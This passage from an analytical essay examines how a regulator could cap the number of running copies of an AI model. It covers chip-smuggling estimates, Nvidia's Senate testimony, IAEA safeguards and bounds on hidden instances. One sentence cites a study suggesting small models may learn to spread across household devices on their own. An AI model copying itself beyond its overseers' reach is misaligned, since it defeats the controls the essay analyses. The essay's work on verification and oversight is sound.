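The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It allows for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. As with internet scans, nobody knows that share, because the cases investigators found don't show how many they missed. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.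 If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply about 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 percent about 3 million.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. It is reassuring that the medians are close, but both ranges are wide and the dealers' figures are rough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

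Comparing two countries' customs records of the same trade can expose a false entry in one of them, even if nobody is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The comparison can't reveal a shipment missing from both records. C4ADS (2026), which searched six months of government records for diverted chips, likewise warns that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

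On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Huang explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, who add other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" and insisted that Nvidia had broken no export laws (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

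Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg, as cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Smuggling could explain the gap of about 50,000, but so could processors in storage or in transit. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Nvidia staff couldn't carry out some inspections.

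So even Nvidia, which designed the chips, can't say where all of them are. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, promised new tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Huang had claimed Nvidia already tracked every chip.

Smuggled chips matter for a cap only if the checker can't find them. Reselling restricted chips is legal within China, so an inspector with access to Chinese data centres might find many of the 660,000 in plain view. Even when a seller's records locate chips correctly, they don't show whose copies the chips run. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statement of the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, who described reports of Chinese developers remotely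 using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### How wide the limit is

The table applies the invented figures of 50 and 500 instances per chip to the published ranges. For untraced chips, it assumes 40 million H100-equivalents are now in operation, a round number that allows for chips sold but not yet installed.

| Capacity the checker can't locate | H100-equivalents | Instances at 50 per chip | Instances at 500 per chip |
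|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 14.5 million to 80 million | 145 million to 800 million |
| Chips not traced to a known site | 8.4 million to 28 million | 420 million to 1.4 billion | 4.2 billion to 14 billion |

The smallest and largest limits differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and a regulator can't use any of them to enforce a cap of ten million copies. They also rest on 90 percent intervals, so the true capacity may lie outside the range. Still, even an uncertain upper limit of 14 billion is useful, because an internet scan can't provide one at all.

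The number of instances per chip also keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. At that rate, a chip that can run 50 instances would be able to run about 88 a year later.

Phones and household devices weaken the limit much more. The Nvidia figures exclude gaming processors and chips for self-driving cars, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip estimates. If a model is small enough to run on a phone, a billion phones could run a billion copies while every accelerator remained accounted for. Nobody can inspect every phone, and the Anthropic study described earlier suggests that small models may learn to spread across household devices on their own.

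A regulator could avoid this problem by capping only models that are too large for such devices. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, far more than a phone's memory. Somebody could split it across many devices, but it would run slowly. But the exemption for small models would matter more each year, because developers keep finding ways to give small models abilities that once required large ones.

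### Correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of undeclared stocks for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its material and facilities, and the IAEA defines its task as verifying that these declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration can be correct in everything it lists and still omit material or facilities, as with the auditor's ten accounts in the payment example.

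Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked that what states declared was correct. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the agency learned about Iraq from two inspections a year of the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. Those facilities were mainly two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and they occupied little more than a quarter of the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The routine inspections had missed it because they covered only what Iraq had declared.

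Even with the new powers in place, Iraq didn't make an honest declaration. According to an IAEA record from 1991, Britain called Iraq's first two declarations under the Security Council's resolution "seriously deficient" and accused Iraq of a concerted campaign to mislead the inspectors.

PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, names South Africa and North Korea as the other cases behind the reforms that followed. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To judge whether it had declared all its enriched uranium, inspectors had to reconstruct years of production from operating records. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In both cases, inspectors could check whether the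 country's declaration was complete because making nuclear material leaves evidence.

The IAEA's board decided in the early 1990s that existing agreements gave the agency the right and duty to check for undeclared material. But its inspectors needed better ways to check, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the Protocol must also report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as some research and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples outside declared facilities.

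With this information the agency can reach what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. It can then reduce inspections of less sensitive facilities, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains. The broader conclusion is the inspectors' judgment, based on a wide search that found no sign of undeclared material or activities, and it doesn't prove that there are none.

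The agency claims less about states without the Protocol. In its results for 2006, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it covered 78 states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no Protocol in force, and concluded only that their *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It reached the same conclusion about Iran while reporting no progress on whether Iran's declarations were complete. An auditor of the payment agents could likewise certify that the *registered* copies spent 80 units without making any claim about the total.

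### Looking for undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI agreements in much the same way. Inspectors would check that declared uses of computing are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they would account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

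For known data centres, inspectors could compare the declared work with physical measurements. Suppose inspectors estimate from a site's power use that 10,000 chips are busy, but the declared jobs need only 9,000. At 50 instances per chip, the other 1,000 could be running 50,000 hidden instances. Baker and colleagues also consider security features inside the chips that record what the chips do, and devices that intercept the data passing between them.

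Inspectors can't meter the power of a building that nobody has found, so there they would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and work by national intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images. States could start using these methods fairly soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods could be more exact, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

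Their proposals deliberately apply only to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for several months. This spares small users from inspection, but it also exempts somebody with 500 chips, enough for 25,000 copies in the running example.

Another approach is to keep a balance of chips, much as nuclear inspectors keep a balance of material. The number missing is the number made, minus those that inspectors have located and those that owners have verifiably destroyed. If a factory made one million chips, inspectors located 930,000 and owners destroyed 40,000, then 30,000 are missing and could run at most 1.5 million instances. Inspectors can calculate this limit without finding the hidden site. They still need a complete list of the factories that make advanced chips, but there are far fewer of those than copies of a model. The Megaspeed figures show what such a balance might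 look like for one customer. Fleet Intelligence could help inspectors locate chips, as could the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount a state might be able to make one from, so it can judge whether the plutonium unaccounted for is enough to be dangerous. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the computing capacity one instance needs, which keeps falling. If 1,000 chips are unaccounted for, they may seem harmless today, but they could run ten times as many copies after a few software improvements.

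Chips are also easier than reactors to misuse without leaving evidence. Running a reactor in a forbidden way changes the composition of its fuel, which inspectors can analyse years later. But a chip that ran hidden copies looks the same afterwards as one that did ordinary work, unless a device was recording what it ran.

An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original in place. A state also has to physically obtain plutonium to use it, whereas an AI user can rent chips in another country and leave them there.

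The comparison with enrichment plants works best for large hidden data centres. A site with 100,000 chips also needs a building, staff and a lot of electricity, and takes months to build. But this helps verifiers only if the hidden copies are concentrated in one place.

### The two-part bound

The earlier headroom calculation used *K*, the amount that known copies had already spent. Nobody knows *K* before the day begins, but the regulator can replace it with *R*, a limit that a ledger or some other gate enforces on all registered instances together. If at most *h* hidden instances each add at most *b*, the total is at most *R* + *hb*, or *R* + (*H*/*m*)*b* if the limit on *h* comes from hardware. To guarantee an overall cap *C*, the regulator must set *R* no higher than *C* − *hb*. For a daily cap, *h* must count every hidden copy that runs at any time that day, which may be more than the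 number running at once. Alternatively, *h* can be the maximum number running at once if *b* limits what each running slot can spend in a day, however many copies take turns in it.

Suppose the firm's ledger limits registered copies to 100 units a day, and the firm has lost track of one accelerator. It has 50 slots, and each slot can spend at most 8 units a day through outside accounts. The bound is 100 + 50 × 8 = 500 units, five times the intended cap. Lowering *R* can't solve this, because the hidden copies could break the cap even if the registered ones spent nothing.

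Lowering *b* can. If the firm sets *R* to 76, the hidden copies may spend 24 units between them, or 0.48 per slot. After a tenfold improvement in efficiency there are 500 slots, and the allowance falls to 0.048. The enforcer must also stop a copy from multiplying its allowance by opening more accounts. Capping only the firm's own account and making *b* zero, by having the bank refuse payments that the ledger hasn't approved, is much simpler. *R* can then stay at 100, wherever the accelerator is.

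When *b* can't be zero, the bound is useful only if the cap is large compared with what the hidden copies could do. Suppose a regulator caps spending by all copies of a model at one billion units a day. Hidden copies in the first example's 50 million slots could spend 400 million units at 8 each, which leaves 600 million for registered copies. With 500 million slots, the hidden copies alone could spend 4 billion.

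A cap on computing avoids this dependence on efficiency. If all copies together may use 100 million chip-hours a day, one million missing chips can add at most 24 million, however many copies they run. The regulator can therefore allow registered copies the other 76 million. Total use would stay within the cap even if efficiency improved tenfold, but the hidden copies could then do ten times as much with their 24 million chip-hours.
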